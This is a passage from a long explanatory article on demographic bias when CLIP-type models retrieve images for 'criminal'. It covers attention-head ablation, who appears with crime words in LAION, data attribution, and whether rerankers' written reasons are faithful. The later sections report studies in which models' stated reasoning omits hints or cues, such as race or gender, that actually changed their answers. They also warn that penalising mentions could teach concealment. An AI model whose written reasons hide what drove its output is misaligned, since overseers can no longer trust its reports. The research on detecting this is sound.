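| Features switched off in | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 at higher resolution |
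|---|---|---|
| Neither encoder | 32.5 | 30.0 |
| Image encoder | 18.3 | 11.2 |
| Text encoder | 8.1 | 21.2 |
| Both | 10.3 | 24.2 |

Switching off features on the text side worked better in the smaller model, while switching them off on the image side worked better in the larger one. Doing both was never the best choice. Some of this may reflect how good each autoencoder was, since the researchers trained one kind on pictures and the other on captions or biographies.

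*Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) reports that the image encoder contributes substantially more to gender bias than the text encoder. But it studied object detection in a model with additional layers that combine text and image, so the finding may not apply to a dual encoder.

Research on the text encoder's individual heads is much thinner. CLIP's text encoder is a transformer too, so its embedding is also a sum of contributions, $t=\sum_j d_j$, and the score before scaling is

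$$v\cdot t=\sum_i\sum_j c_i\cdot d_j$$

where $c_i$ now stands for any part of the image encoder and $d_j$ for any part of the text encoder. Each entry shows how much one part on the image side and one on the text side add together. Nobody appears to have published such a table for a crime word, or a head-level study of demographic bias in SigLIP 2 or Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Qwen3-VL-Embedding would be an interesting case, because the query and the picture go through the same network in separate runs. A tester could average out one head for the query alone, for the pictures alone and for both, and compare the three rankings for "criminal".

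## Where in the training data did the association come from?

Averaging out an attention head can show which part of CLIP raises a portrait's score for "criminal", but to explain why training shaped that part as it did, researchers have to study the captioned pictures CLIP was trained on. OpenAI hasn't released the 400 million image-caption pairs used to train the original CLIP, so most of the evidence comes from LAION-400M and LAION-2B, two public collections of web images used to train open copies of CLIP.

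### How captions teach an association

Contrastive training rewards a model for using any visible feature that helps match captions to pictures, which can include the appearance of a group of people. Suppose that members of one group appear in 5% of a collection's pictures of people, but in 15% of those whose captions contain a crime word. A picture of someone from this group is then three times as likely as the average picture of a person to have a crime caption. A model with no other information about the pictures would lower its loss by tripling the odds that such a picture matches a crime caption. Because CLIP multiplies cosine similarities by up to 100, a rise of only 0.011 in similarity would be enough ($e^{1.1}\approx 3$), and that could move a portrait a long way up the ranking.

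The model can also use the rest of the picture to match it to a caption. If handcuffs appeared in every picture with a crime caption and in no others, the face would add nothing to the match, and training wouldn't reward using it. A group's appearance is most useful for matching when the caption mentions crime but the picture shows no other sign of it, as with a portrait of a suspect in a news report.

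### Counting the people in LAION-400M

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* set out to measure how often each group appears with crime words. The researchers used the 376 million image-text pairs they had been able to download by September 2022. An object detector, YOLO11, drew 277 million boxes around people. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because labels for perceived gender became unreliable below that size, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. One person checked 200 pictures and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box.

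There were too many people to label by hand, about 200 million, so the researchers used three models that accept both images and text to label perceived gender in 3 million boxes. They then trained a faster classifier on 100,000 of these examples, nearly all of which had received the same label from all three models. The classifier was right on 97.2% of examples held back from training, and on 95% and 90% of examples in two collections labeled by humans.

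For perceived race, they began with pictures whose captions contained a country name or another term linked to one of seven groups, then again kept only those on which the three models agreed. The resulting classifier was right 87.4% of the time. That figure probably overstates its accuracy on pictures in general, since pictures on which three models and a caption agree are easier to classify than most.

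On 648 pictures, the classifier's race labels agreed with those of two human annotators with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.638, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654. The classifier is therefore about as reliable as a person, but people often disagree, especially over who looks White, Latino or Middle Eastern. The classifier also labelled more than half of the boxes "unclear".

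The researchers' choice of training pictures for the classifier may have introduced an error. If many captions that name Middle Eastern countries come from war reporting, the classifier could have learned to treat soldiers and rubble as signs that a person is Middle Eastern. This would exaggerate the link between Middle Eastern people and crime words.

### Who appears with crime words?

The researchers then retrieved every picture whose caption contained one of 63 crime words, adapted from a list by Hamidieh and colleagues. They left out pictures in which the group was mixed or unclear, and compared each group's share of the rest with its share of the whole collection.

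| Perceived group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A rise of 206% means that the share of Middle Eastern people roughly tripled, as in the invented example. The figures are relative, so they don't show which group appears most often. The collection has about four times as many White people as Black people. Even after the White share falls by 22% and the Black share rises by 51%, pictures with crime captions would still include about two White people for every Black person. CLIP can still learn to link crime words with Black faces, because Black people appear more often with those words than elsewhere, and that difference helps it match captions to pictures.

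Among captions that weren't neutral, 40% of those on pictures of Middle Eastern people were negative, the highest share for any group. The researchers also had a model describe each person, then used sparse autoencoders to find recurring topics in the descriptions. Firearms and the military stood out for Middle Eastern men, while the topics for Black men included assault and injury, as well as basketball and football. This suggests that much of the association comes from the kinds of events that pictures of each group are used to illustrate on web pages.

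None of these figures is for "criminal" alone, and the person pictured with a crime caption may not be the offender. A caption about an assault may accompany a picture of the victim, a police officer or a neighbour who spoke to reporters. The count doesn't distinguish between them, and neither does contrastive training, which matches a caption with the whole picture rather than with one person in it.

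### Criminal lawyers and film titles

A crime word in a caption may also have nothing to do with anyone's guilt. A solicitor's portrait may be captioned "criminal lawyer", and *Criminal Minds* is a television series. Denzel Washington starred in the 2007 film *American Gangster*, so a still captioned with the title pairs a well-known Black actor's face with the word "gangster". The researchers removed words that don't clearly point to crime, such as "insane", but their list still includes "battery", "warrant", "conviction" and "assassin". A photo captioned "man holding a car battery" could therefore be counted as having a crime caption.

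These other senses could make the figures too low or too high. If half of the captions had nothing to do with crime and their pictures showed the same mix of people as the whole collection, the rise for Black people in the other half would be about 102% instead of 51%. If many of the pictures of Black people came from captions that named films or albums, the rise for Black people among captions about real crime would be smaller than 51%. Reading a few hundred captions for each word would help settle this.

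CLIP's text encoder can partly separate the senses of "criminal" in a query such as "criminal lawyer", because it embeds the whole phrase. The word "criminal" alone lacks that context, so its embedding may lie partly in the direction of lawyers' portraits. Hamidieh and colleagues found that "attorney" was the occupation OpenCLIP associated most strongly with White faces, with an association score of 0.87. A search for "criminal" might return a White man in a suit because many lawyers advertise criminal defence, but this is a guess that no one seems to have tested.

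Captions like these may be common. Hong, Kohno and colleagues explain in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) that the captions in such collections are mostly alt-text, which websites attach to pictures for people who can't see them. Search engines also read alt-text, so many site owners write it to attract visitors rather than to describe the picture. A law firm, for example, has a reason to put "criminal" in the alt-text for photos of its partners.

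### Does the data predict the model's bias?

An imbalance in the captions matters only if the model learns it. In an early check, Hamidieh and colleagues counted pronouns in LAION-400M captions. Among captions with a gendered pronoun, 69.0% of those containing "nurse" had a female pronoun, compared with 25.8% of those containing "CEO". These imbalances matched the stereotypes in OpenCLIP, but the check covered only a few occupations and relied on captions that included a pronoun.

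*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* could use the pictures themselves because it had a label for every person in them. Its main test covered 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, the paper took the pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. It then used the association score to measure the gender bias of a CLIP model trained on the same collection.

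A straight line relating the two measures accounted for 71% of the variation in the model's bias when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and for 57% and 64% with two other sets of pictures. Twelve CLIP models showed similar trends, and curved lines improved the fit by only one to three percentage points. This is good evidence that much of CLIP's gender bias follows simple counts of who appears with which word, but it is a correlation, because the researchers didn't change the captions and retrain the model.

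These percentages are of limited use in explaining a search for "criminal" because they concern gender. The researchers tried the same analysis for race, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White. Black and Middle Eastern people do appear disproportionately with crime words in the training data, and audits show that some CLIP models link such words with these groups, but nobody has measured how much of the models' association comes from that pattern in the data.

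The relationship was also weak, though still positive, among the 59 crime words the researchers tested, each of which occurred at least 100 times. All but "felony" leaned towards men in both the captions and the model. The researchers attribute the weak correlation to the small number of words. Another likely reason is that crime words differ little in how far they lean towards men, which makes it hard to predict which will lean further. The counts can therefore explain why crime words in general favour pictures of men, but not why "criminal" does so more or less than "thief".

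### Links through other words

Part of the remaining variation may come from indirect associations, in which a word becomes linked to a group through other words. Suppose that images captioned with "criminal" show every group equally often, but that "criminal" often appears with "suspect", and that images captioned with "suspect" but not "criminal" mostly show young Black men. Training on captions that contain both words would pull their embeddings closer together, so "criminal" could come to match images of young Black men even though the images captioned with it show all groups equally.

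Direct counts miss indirect links, in which an association with one group spreads through a network of words that occur together. The researchers propose tracing this spread but leave it for later work. An indirect link would also be hard to remove by deleting offensive pairs, because no pair in the example is offensive on its own.

### Does more data make it worse?

LAION-2B is nearly six times the size of LAION-400M. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, compared models of the same design that had learned from one or the other. They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt. Each model had to choose among eight labels: the seven crime-related and animal labels from OpenAI's test of CLIP, plus "human being". The table gives the share of men's portraits that two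 of the designs labelled "criminal":

| Men | Larger model, 400M pairs | Larger model, 2B pairs | Smaller model, 400M pairs | Smaller model, 2B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12.4% | 77.4% | 99.5% | 79.6% |
| Latino | 1.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 51.0% |
| White | 8.1% | 61.3% | 89.2% | 33.3% |
| Asian | 0.0% | 28.8% | 88.9% | 9.6% |

Birhane and colleagues report that the rates for Black and Latino men rose by 65% and 69% in larger models and fell by 20% and 47% in smaller ones. These figures are percentage points, and each pair matches a single design in the table, ViT-L/14 for the rises and ViT-B/32 for the falls. The rate for White men also rose by 53 points in ViT-L/14 and fell by 56 points in ViT-B/32. In ViT-B/16, another small design, the rates for Black and Latino men fell by 40 and 46 points.

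In the larger model, the average probability of "criminal" for Black men rose by 63 points, but that of "suspicious person" fell by 65. For Latino men, "criminal" rose by 69 points and "suspicious person" fell by 75. The extra data mostly shifted probability from one crime-related label to another, which a chart of "criminal" alone can't show. Because each portrait's probability is divided among the labels, the test also doesn't establish that these men would rank higher in a search for "criminal".

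The models differed in more than size. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that batch size and the number of training rounds probably affected the results, and that a different choice of labels could reverse them. But they argue that they followed standard procedure at every step and still couldn't avoid harmful results.

*Data Matters Most* suggests that the source of the data matters as much as its quantity. It compares OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which has the same training objective but different data. A larger encoder reduced gender bias in OpenAI's models but increased gender and racial bias in OpenCLIP, so no general rule such as "bigger models are more biased" fits both families. Increasing OpenCLIP's training data from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION increased bias further.

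### Impressions that people share

More data may also teach a model subtler prejudices. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested 43 CLIP models on 1,004 computer-generated faces. At least 30 people had rated each face on 34 attributes, from hair colour to trustworthiness. For each attribute, they took the model's score for how well a face matched one phrase, such as "someone who is outgoing", and subtracted its score for an opposite phrase, such as "someone who is shy". They then checked whether CLIP ordered the faces as people had.

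CLIP came closest to human ratings on the attributes that people agreed on most. The rank correlation between human agreement and CLIP's similarity to people was 0.72 to 0.76 in the three families of models tested, and agreement predicted that similarity better than the size of the model or its dataset did. This makes sense if captions are the source, because an impression that most people share will appear in many captions, while conflicting impressions will partly cancel out. The same would apply to any shared idea of who "looks like a criminal".

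The amount of data mattered most for attributes that nobody can see. For half of the attributes, models trained on 400 million pairs matched people significantly more closely than models trained on 80 million. Increasing the data to 2 billion pairs made little difference, except for trustworthiness and sexuality. Without a correction for multiple tests, 34 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce one or two exceptions by chance, so this result is worth replicating. "Criminal" wasn't one of the attributes, but like trustworthiness it can't be seen, so it may follow a similar pattern.

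### Data selected by an older CLIP

LAION's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to choose its captions, so the captions aren't a plain sample of what people write on the web. They collected pictures and alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, scored each pair with CLIP, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B. For the wider collection that includes LAION-2B, the filter cut about 50 billion pairs to 5 billion.

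A new model can inherit associations from an older model used to filter its training data. Suppose the web contains 1,000 portraits captioned "criminal" from each of two groups, and the older CLIP scores 30% of group A's above the threshold but only 20% of group B's. The filtered collection then has 300 such portraits from group A and 200 from group B. A model trained on it gets one and a half times as many "criminal" portraits from group A as from group B, although the web had equal numbers.

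Hong and colleagues examined how this kind of filter changed DataComp, another large collection built in a similar way. The filter was more likely to drop material related to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some groups that were already rare lost more than common ones. Stock photography and US and British news sites passed the filter at much higher rates than average. This matters for "criminal" because news sites publish pictures of suspects and stock sites sell pictures of masked burglars. Measuring the filter's effect on "criminal" would require comparing who appears with the word before and after filtering.

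This also limits what can be explained by counting examples in LAION. If Middle Eastern people appear with crime words three times as often as expected, some of the excess could come from the web and some from OpenAI's model. Any part that came from the model would originally have come from OpenAI's unreleased training data, which nobody outside the company can check.

Model-written captions could pass on associations in the same way. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used a model to describe each person, and crime words were rare in the descriptions, at 0.1% to 0.3%. They were nearly three times as common for men as for women, and twice as common for Middle Eastern people as for White people. The paper notes that some of these words have innocent explanations, such as writing visible in the picture, and that it is hard to separate the describing model's bias from what the pictures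 show.

### Tracing one score to particular pairs

Counts describe a whole collection, but someone whose portrait comes up for "criminal" may want to know which captioned pictures caused it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that retraining a model without each example in turn usually takes far too much computation, so researchers use influence functions, a technique from statistics, to estimate the effect of removing each one.

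Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, set out the standard version. It assumes that the loss is a sum with one term, $\ell_i$, for each training example. Give each term a weight of 1, and calculate how the trained model would change if one weight fell slightly. Extending that small change all the way to a weight of 0 gives an estimate of what removing the example would do. For a portrait's score $s$, the estimated change is

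$$\Delta s\approx \nabla s^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ describes how the pair's loss changes with the model's parameters, and $\nabla s$ describes how the score changes with them. The matrix $H$ records how sharply the total loss curves in each direction, and its inverse $H^{-1}$ accounts for how changing the parameters would affect the loss on the other pairs. If the result is negative, removing the pair should lower the portrait's score, so the pair had been raising it.

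CLIP's loss doesn't fit this assumption, because each pair also supplies wrong answers for every other pair in its batch. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, each pair affects 65,534 terms besides its own two, so there is no single term to reduce. A pair's effect also depends on what else is in the batch. The model learns more about the word "criminal" from a mugshot with that caption when the other images are mugshots than when they are wedding cakes.

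Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the loss with and without an item. Their estimates closely matched the results of real retraining and were up to 1,000 times faster to compute. However, the researchers tested the method on models for survival analysis, networks and ranking, not on CLIP.

*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) does deal with CLIP, and separately estimates a training pair's effect as a right answer and as a wrong answer. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on small labelled datasets, removed 10% of the examples and compared their estimate with real retraining. On pictures of food, the estimated model was 84.87% accurate and the retrained one 84.93%, and the estimate took about a tenth of the time. But accuracy stayed between 84.8% and 84.9% whether they removed random, helpful or harmful examples, so almost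 any estimate would have looked accurate. When they deliberately mislabelled some of the training pictures, the eight that the method flagged most strongly were all mislabelled, which is better evidence that it works.

### What TRAK found in a small CLIP

The most convincing test so far is in *TRAK* (2023). *TRAK* treats the two halves of CLIP's loss as separate classification problems. It replaces the model with a linear approximation, compresses each example's gradient to a few thousand numbers, and averages the results over several trained models.

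The researchers trained small CLIP models on COCO and chose 100 picture-caption pairs that weren't in the training data. For each pair, they removed the 400 training pairs that TRAK rated most helpful, less than 0.5% of the total, and retrained from scratch ten times. The cosine similarity between the picture and its caption fell by an average of 0.36. Removing the 400 most similar pairs instead lowered it by only 0.11, and removing the pairs TracIn, an older method, chose had no significant effect.

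Searching LAION for the captioned pictures most like the portrait may not find the ones that led CLIP to match it with "criminal". In one of TRAK's examples, the target was a picture of giraffes whose caption didn't mention giraffes. The most similar training pairs all showed giraffes, but the pairs that most strengthened the match had captions with the phrase "a couple of animals", and often showed other animals. In another example, the most similar training pair had weakened the match. Likewise, the pairs that taught CLIP to match a portrait with "criminal" might have that word in their captions but show nothing resembling the portrait. *GUDA* (2026), which traces generated images to groups of training images, also warns that similarity doesn't measure the effect of removing the data.

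LAION-400M has thousands of times as many pairs as COCO, and averaging over several CLIP models trained on it would take a huge amount of computation. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes its work as the first successful attribution for a model as large as Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION. Its method learns from a slower one which training images matter, then finds them with a quick search. But it explains generated images, and there seems to be no comparable result for rankings by a full-sized CLIP.

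Even a perfect method might not produce a useful list, because if a million captions each raised a portrait's score for "criminal" by a tiny amount, the top ten would explain almost nothing. Measuring the combined effect of many pairs would be more useful. With the labels for LAION-400M, researchers could train two small models, one on the original data and one on data rebalanced so that each demographic group makes up the same share of pairs with crime words as of other pairs, and then search the same portraits with both. The researchers who made the labels recommend rebalanced data for studying race. Outsiders can't do the same for SigLIP 2 or Qwen3-VL-Embedding, because their makers haven't released the training data.

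## Can a model's written reasons for choosing an image be trusted?

Heat maps, head ablations and influence functions all produce numbers that a specialist has to interpret. Some newer search systems pass their initial results to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, which writes out its reasoning before it ranks the images. After a search for "criminal", anyone could read the model's stated reasons for putting one man's portrait first.

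### A reranker that writes before it ranks

*V-Retrver* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. An ordinary embedding search first finds the 50 best candidates. The reranker, a version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, then receives the query, the numbered candidates and an instruction to rank them all. It writes an analysis and can use two tools, at most twice in total. One tool shows the model up to four of the pictures again for closer inspection, and the other enlarges part of a picture. The output ends with the new ranking, given as a list of candidate numbers.

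In one example, the request is for a lighter blue shirt with more buttons. The system's written reasoning covers five candidates, describing two as too dark and noting that the fourth has several buttons while the third has only one. The system then looks more closely at the third and fourth shirts and ranks the fourth first.

The researchers trained the reranker in three stages. It first learned to imitate reasoning texts from a larger model. They then had it write several texts for each query, and trained it further on those that kept to the format and ended in a correct ranking. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely. The reward was

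$$R=0.2\,r_{\text{format}}+0.8\,r_{\text{rank}}+r_{\text{tool}}$$

The first term checks the layout. The second is highest when the correct picture comes first, with similar but wrong ones below it. The third adds 0.2 if the reranker used a tool and put the correct picture first, and subtracts 0.1 for every tool use after the first. No term checks whether the text is true or whether the ranking follows from it. A text with a false reason could also pass in the second stage if its final list was right.

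On M-BEIR, a benchmark of varied retrieval tasks, V-Retrver placed the correct item in the top five or ten 69.7% of the time on average. Qwen2.5-VL without this training scored 46.7%, and Retrv-R1, an earlier reranker that reasons without the visual tools, scored 69.2%. V-Retrver's advantage over LamRA, a system that doesn't write out its reasoning, depended on the query. For typed captions and COCO photographs, V-Retrver scored 87.5% and LamRA 85.2%. On one dataset of queries that combine a picture with a requested change, V-Retrver scored 73.5% and LamRA 63.3%. Writing out the reasoning may help most when there are details to compare, and "criminal" gives a reranker very few. However, the COCO task also left less room for improvement.

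### Reasoning about a failed search

UniME-R1, which Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning from Failures*, also uses written reasoning to search again. An embedding model finds five candidates, and a second model, the adviser, receives them along with the query. The adviser's output has five parts:

- a comparison of each candidate with the query
- a new ranking
- a verdict on whether any candidate matches
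- a hint about what the embedding model confused
- a fuller description of what the user wants

If the verdict is yes, the user gets the new ranking. If the verdict is no, the system adds the hint and the description to the query, computes a new embedding and searches the whole collection again.

The adviser learned first from about 643,000 sample outputs written by a stronger model, then through reinforcement learning on about 13,000 examples. The rewards covered the format, the verdict, the ranking and how well the new description separated the right item from similar wrong ones. On a benchmark of images, videos and documents, the overall score rose from 63.5 for the first search to 69.9. In a separate test with a much larger adviser, the score was 65.6 when the adviser reasoned from the query alone and 68.5 when it reasoned from the actual first results.

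The hint and the description become part of the next query, so a tester can measure their direct effect. Suppose a search for "criminal" led the adviser to write "a rough-looking man facing the camera". Those words would favour such portraits throughout the collection. A tester could delete "man", repeat the second search and count how many men disappear from the results.

Unlike a plain top-k search, the adviser can also report that nothing matches, as it should when a search for "criminal" covers only ordinary portraits. But UniME-R1 then searches again, so the user would still get a page of faces.

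### Does the text decide the ranking?

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the query, the images and everything written so far. With $q$ for the query, $C$ for the candidate pictures, $r$ for the reasoning text and $y$ for the ranking,

$$p(r,y\mid q,C)=p(r\mid q,C)\;p(y\mid q,C,r)$$

The last factor depends on $r$, so the written reasoning can affect the ranking. It also depends on $C$, so the ranking can draw directly on the pictures and use a cue that the reasoning never mentions, even if that cue matters most.

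In one of V-Retrver's own examples, the written reasoning doesn't explain the ranking. The query combines a picture of a desk with a request for a smaller monitor and an additional laptop. According to the reasoning, the first candidate is the query picture itself and "matches perfectly", yet the system ranks it third. That may be sensible, since the user asked for something different from the picture they supplied, but the reasoning doesn't mention this.

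The order of writing also matters, because reasons a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. V-Retrver writes its reasoning before the ranking.

A ranking may also combine several runs of a model, each with its own written reasoning, so the text from any one run explains only part of the final order. In *MARVEL*, Kasem, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rerank text documents with step-by-step reasoning. They combined five runs to even out the differences between them, which raised the score from 36.2 to 37.9.

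### When a different model supplies the reasons

CLIP doesn't produce text, so people may ask a chatbot why CLIP ranked a portrait first for "criminal". The chatbot can only guess, because it receives the portrait and the word but not CLIP's embeddings or any other part of its calculation. It draws on its own training to give a plausible reason, such as "The plain backdrop resembles a mugshot", which might be correct.

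A tester can check how reliable such explanations are by telling the chatbot that CLIP's lowest-ranked portrait came first. If the chatbot explains this false result as confidently as a real one, its explanations are weak evidence of how CLIP ranks images.

A chatbot can still suggest features to test, such as the backdrop or the man's expression. It can also put measured results into plain language, such as how much each concept contributed to a score. The measurements are then the evidence, so a reader should be able to see the numbers alongside the text.

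### Planted hints

When the same model chooses an image and writes the reasons for its choice, researchers can test those reasons by adding a cue, checking that it changes the choice, and seeing whether the reasons mention it. Anthropic ran this kind of test in 2025 with misleading hints in text questions. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, reports that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out the hints that had influenced them, with mention rates as low as 25%.

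Young extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models, which write a long "thinking" text before a shorter answer for the user. Young paired 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and examined the 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
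|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In about two thirds of the cases, the answer alone gave no sign of the hint. A search service that shows users a short explanation and hides the longer text could have the same problem.

These figures are rough because Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear without any reference to the hint, and the search misses paraphrases. A model might also have chosen some of the wrong answers without a hint. Young cites a companion study in which measured faithfulness varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on how the texts were judged.

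### Cues in pictures

Models' written reasons mention visual cues less often than cues in the text. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models, beginning with 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. Each question had two versions, one with a cue pointing to the right answer and one with a cue pointing to the wrong answer. Some cues were in the text, such as an asterisk beside an option, and others were in the picture, such as a thicker box around one object.

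GPT-4.1 then judged whether each reasoning text relied on the cue, mentioned but dismissed it, or left it out. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning cited cues much more often than the other models, which hardly ever did. Even the reasoning models cited written hints more often than visual ones, and they almost never cited the thickness of the box or whether an object was on the left or right.

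The researchers also used two sets of photographs with built-in correlations. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond hair is more common among women, and the models had to say whether a person was blond. In Waterbirds, the background often suggests the type of bird. The table shows how far accuracy fell when the correlation pointed the wrong way, and how often the text cited the cue as a reason:

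| Model | Fall in accuracy, gender | Gender cited | Fall in accuracy, background | Background cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 points | 0% | 7 points | 70% |
| o4-mini | 7 points | 0% | 11 points | 87% |
| QVQ-72B | 8 points | 1% | 34 points | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 6 points | 0% | 48 points | 41% |

Only one of the 12 models, QVQ-72B, ever mentioned gender in its written reasons. A fall of five points suggests that gender changed only a small share of the answers, so even faithful reasons would seldom mention it. This can only be part of the explanation, because the background had nearly as small an effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, yet its reasons mentioned the background 70% of the time.

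Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when using it seems reasonable. A model would then be more likely to cite a lake as a reason for calling something a water bird than to cite a person's gender as a reason for calling their hair blond. If that is right, race is among the cues a model is least likely to cite for "criminal".

One weakness is that the portraits of men and women were of different people. Blond men may have shorter or darker hair than blond women, which would be harder to classify even for a model that ignored gender.

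### Newer results

*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) suggests that better vision doesn't by itself make a model's written reasons reliable. The benchmark tests models with questions about the differences between two similar pictures. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for detecting differences but only 58.3% for describing them faithfully in its reasoning.

Long texts can also stray from what the image shows. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that models reconsidered what was in an image less often as the text went on, but reconsidered their own argument most often about halfway through. V-Retrver's tools may help because they bring image details back in partway through the process. Across four tasks, the version with tools averaged 67.2%, compared with 61.8% for one trained the same way without them. These figures measure rankings and don't show whether the reasons are true.

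*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) points out that many faithfulness tests use questions with a correct answer, which makes it hard to tell whether an explanation is unfaithful or the question was just difficult. The query "criminal" avoids this problem because no ordinary portrait is a correct answer.

### Written reasons for the label "criminal"

The study closest to the search for "criminal" is *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* by Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2025). They gave five small vision-language models 420 FairFace portraits, 30 for each combination of seven racial groups and two genders. The models had to choose from 31 occupation labels and the label "Criminal".

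Some of the reasons were openly prejudiced. One model labelled a man "Criminal" on the grounds that turbans are "often associated with certain criminal subcultures or gangs". Another took a turban and a beard as signs of a "Homemaker". A third described a portrait of a Black man as a police mugshot, although FairFace pictures come from Flickr.

Other reasons must have been incomplete. The same model cited a smile as a sign of an engineer in a man's portrait and of a homemaker in a woman's, so something besides the smile must have led to the different answers. Desai and colleagues suspect that the models often base a choice on cues that their justifications don't mention.

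When asked for reasons, the model still gave the label "Criminal" mostly to men. The peak count for "Criminal" fell from 8 to 5, a change small enough to be chance. The model also had to write the label before its reasons, so the reasons couldn't have changed the label. If asking for reasons had any effect, it came from the longer instructions.

### A swap test for "criminal"

A better test would change a person's apparent race in an otherwise matched picture and compare both the image's ranking and the model's written reasons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to test seven language models on written job, loan and university applications, changing one detail at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for others with the same finances. Where the decision changed,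 only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one pair, the written reasons described the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

For "criminal", a tester could assemble 500 lists of ten portraits and make two versions of each, identical except that one man appears Black in the first and White in the second. The reranker would order every list, and the tester would record whether the man reached the top three. Here are some invented results:

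| | White version in the top three | White version lower |
|---|---|---|
| Black version in the top three | 90 lists | 42 lists |
| Black version lower | 18 lists | 350 lists |

The 440 lists with the same outcome for both versions don't help to show which way race pushed the ranking. McNemar's test, which both Balasubramanian and Arcuschin and their colleagues used, compares the other two counts, $b$ and $c$:

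$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(42-18)^2}{42+18}=9.6$$

The Black version reached the top three 4.8 percentage points more often. A difference this large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand tests.

The tester would then read the texts for the 60 lists in which the outcome changed. Arcuschin and colleagues call an influence unverbalised if it is mentioned in no more than 30% of such cases. But if the reranker's choices vary from run to run, some of the 60 changes are due to chance. Chance should produce equal numbers of changes in both directions, so race might account for only about 24 of them, and it would be wrong to expect a mention of race in all 60 cases. Ranking identical lists twice would show how often the outcome changes by chance.

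Searching the texts for the word "race" can miss its influence. The man's expression is the same in both versions, so if the text describes it as "menacing" in one and "tired" in the other, race may have changed the description as well as the ranking. A mention of race also doesn't prove that it influenced the ranking. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote about applicants' backgrounds, sometimes only to call them irrelevant.

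The test should allow for an effect in either direction. All the race and gender effects that Arcuschin and colleagues flagged favoured minorities and women, but they studied written applications, and pairing a crime word with portraits could produce the opposite effect. The test also needs the usual controls, which are a search for "person" and a face redrawn without changing its apparent race.

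Showing the two versions side by side would be simpler, but it makes the racial difference obvious, which could change both the choice and the stated reason. Separate lists are closer to a real search. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* uses side-by-side pairs for income, education and perceived safety, and the model answers with a single letter. There appears to be no published swap test of a reasoning reranker with a crime word.

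### Why written reasons are still useful

The comment about turbans is alarming, but it is easy to find and challenge, whereas a CLIP score based on the same association would be just a number. A service could scan its reranker's written reasons for references to race, religion or clothing and have a person review those searches. Users could object to a specific claim, such as that a Flickr portrait is a mugshot.

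Arcuschin and colleagues cite other researchers' argument that a model needs to write out its steps when a problem is hard enough, which makes the text worth monitoring even if it is incomplete. Comparing the buttons on five shirts might be hard enough, but choosing the face that looks most like a "criminal" probably isn't, since a model can do that without intermediate steps.

What a model's written reasons mention is therefore better evidence than what they leave out. If they mention a turban, that is a good reason to test whether turbans affect which images the model returns, but the absence of any mention of race doesn't show that race had no effect. Training could make even the mentions weaker evidence. If developers penalised every mention of race, the model might learn to leave out the word and keep using the cue.

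Even a completely faithful explanation from a reranker covers only the pictures it received. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of pictures of men and women, but the embedding search for "criminal" passes on 40 of men and 10 of women. A reranker that did not use gender would tend to put about eight pictures of men in the top ten, and its explanation need not mention gender. UniME-R1's hint and description can change which pictures its second search returns, but an embedding model still scores them. A tester would have to examine the first embedding search to explain why its results were mostly men.

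## How can an explanation be tested, and what can it not establish?

Suppose that a heat map, a list of concepts and a reranker's written reasons all say that one man's portrait came third for "criminal" because of its plain grey backdrop. The agreement is encouraging, but a mugshot backdrop is also what most people would guess, so all three could be plausible and wrong. A tester can check the claim in four ways:

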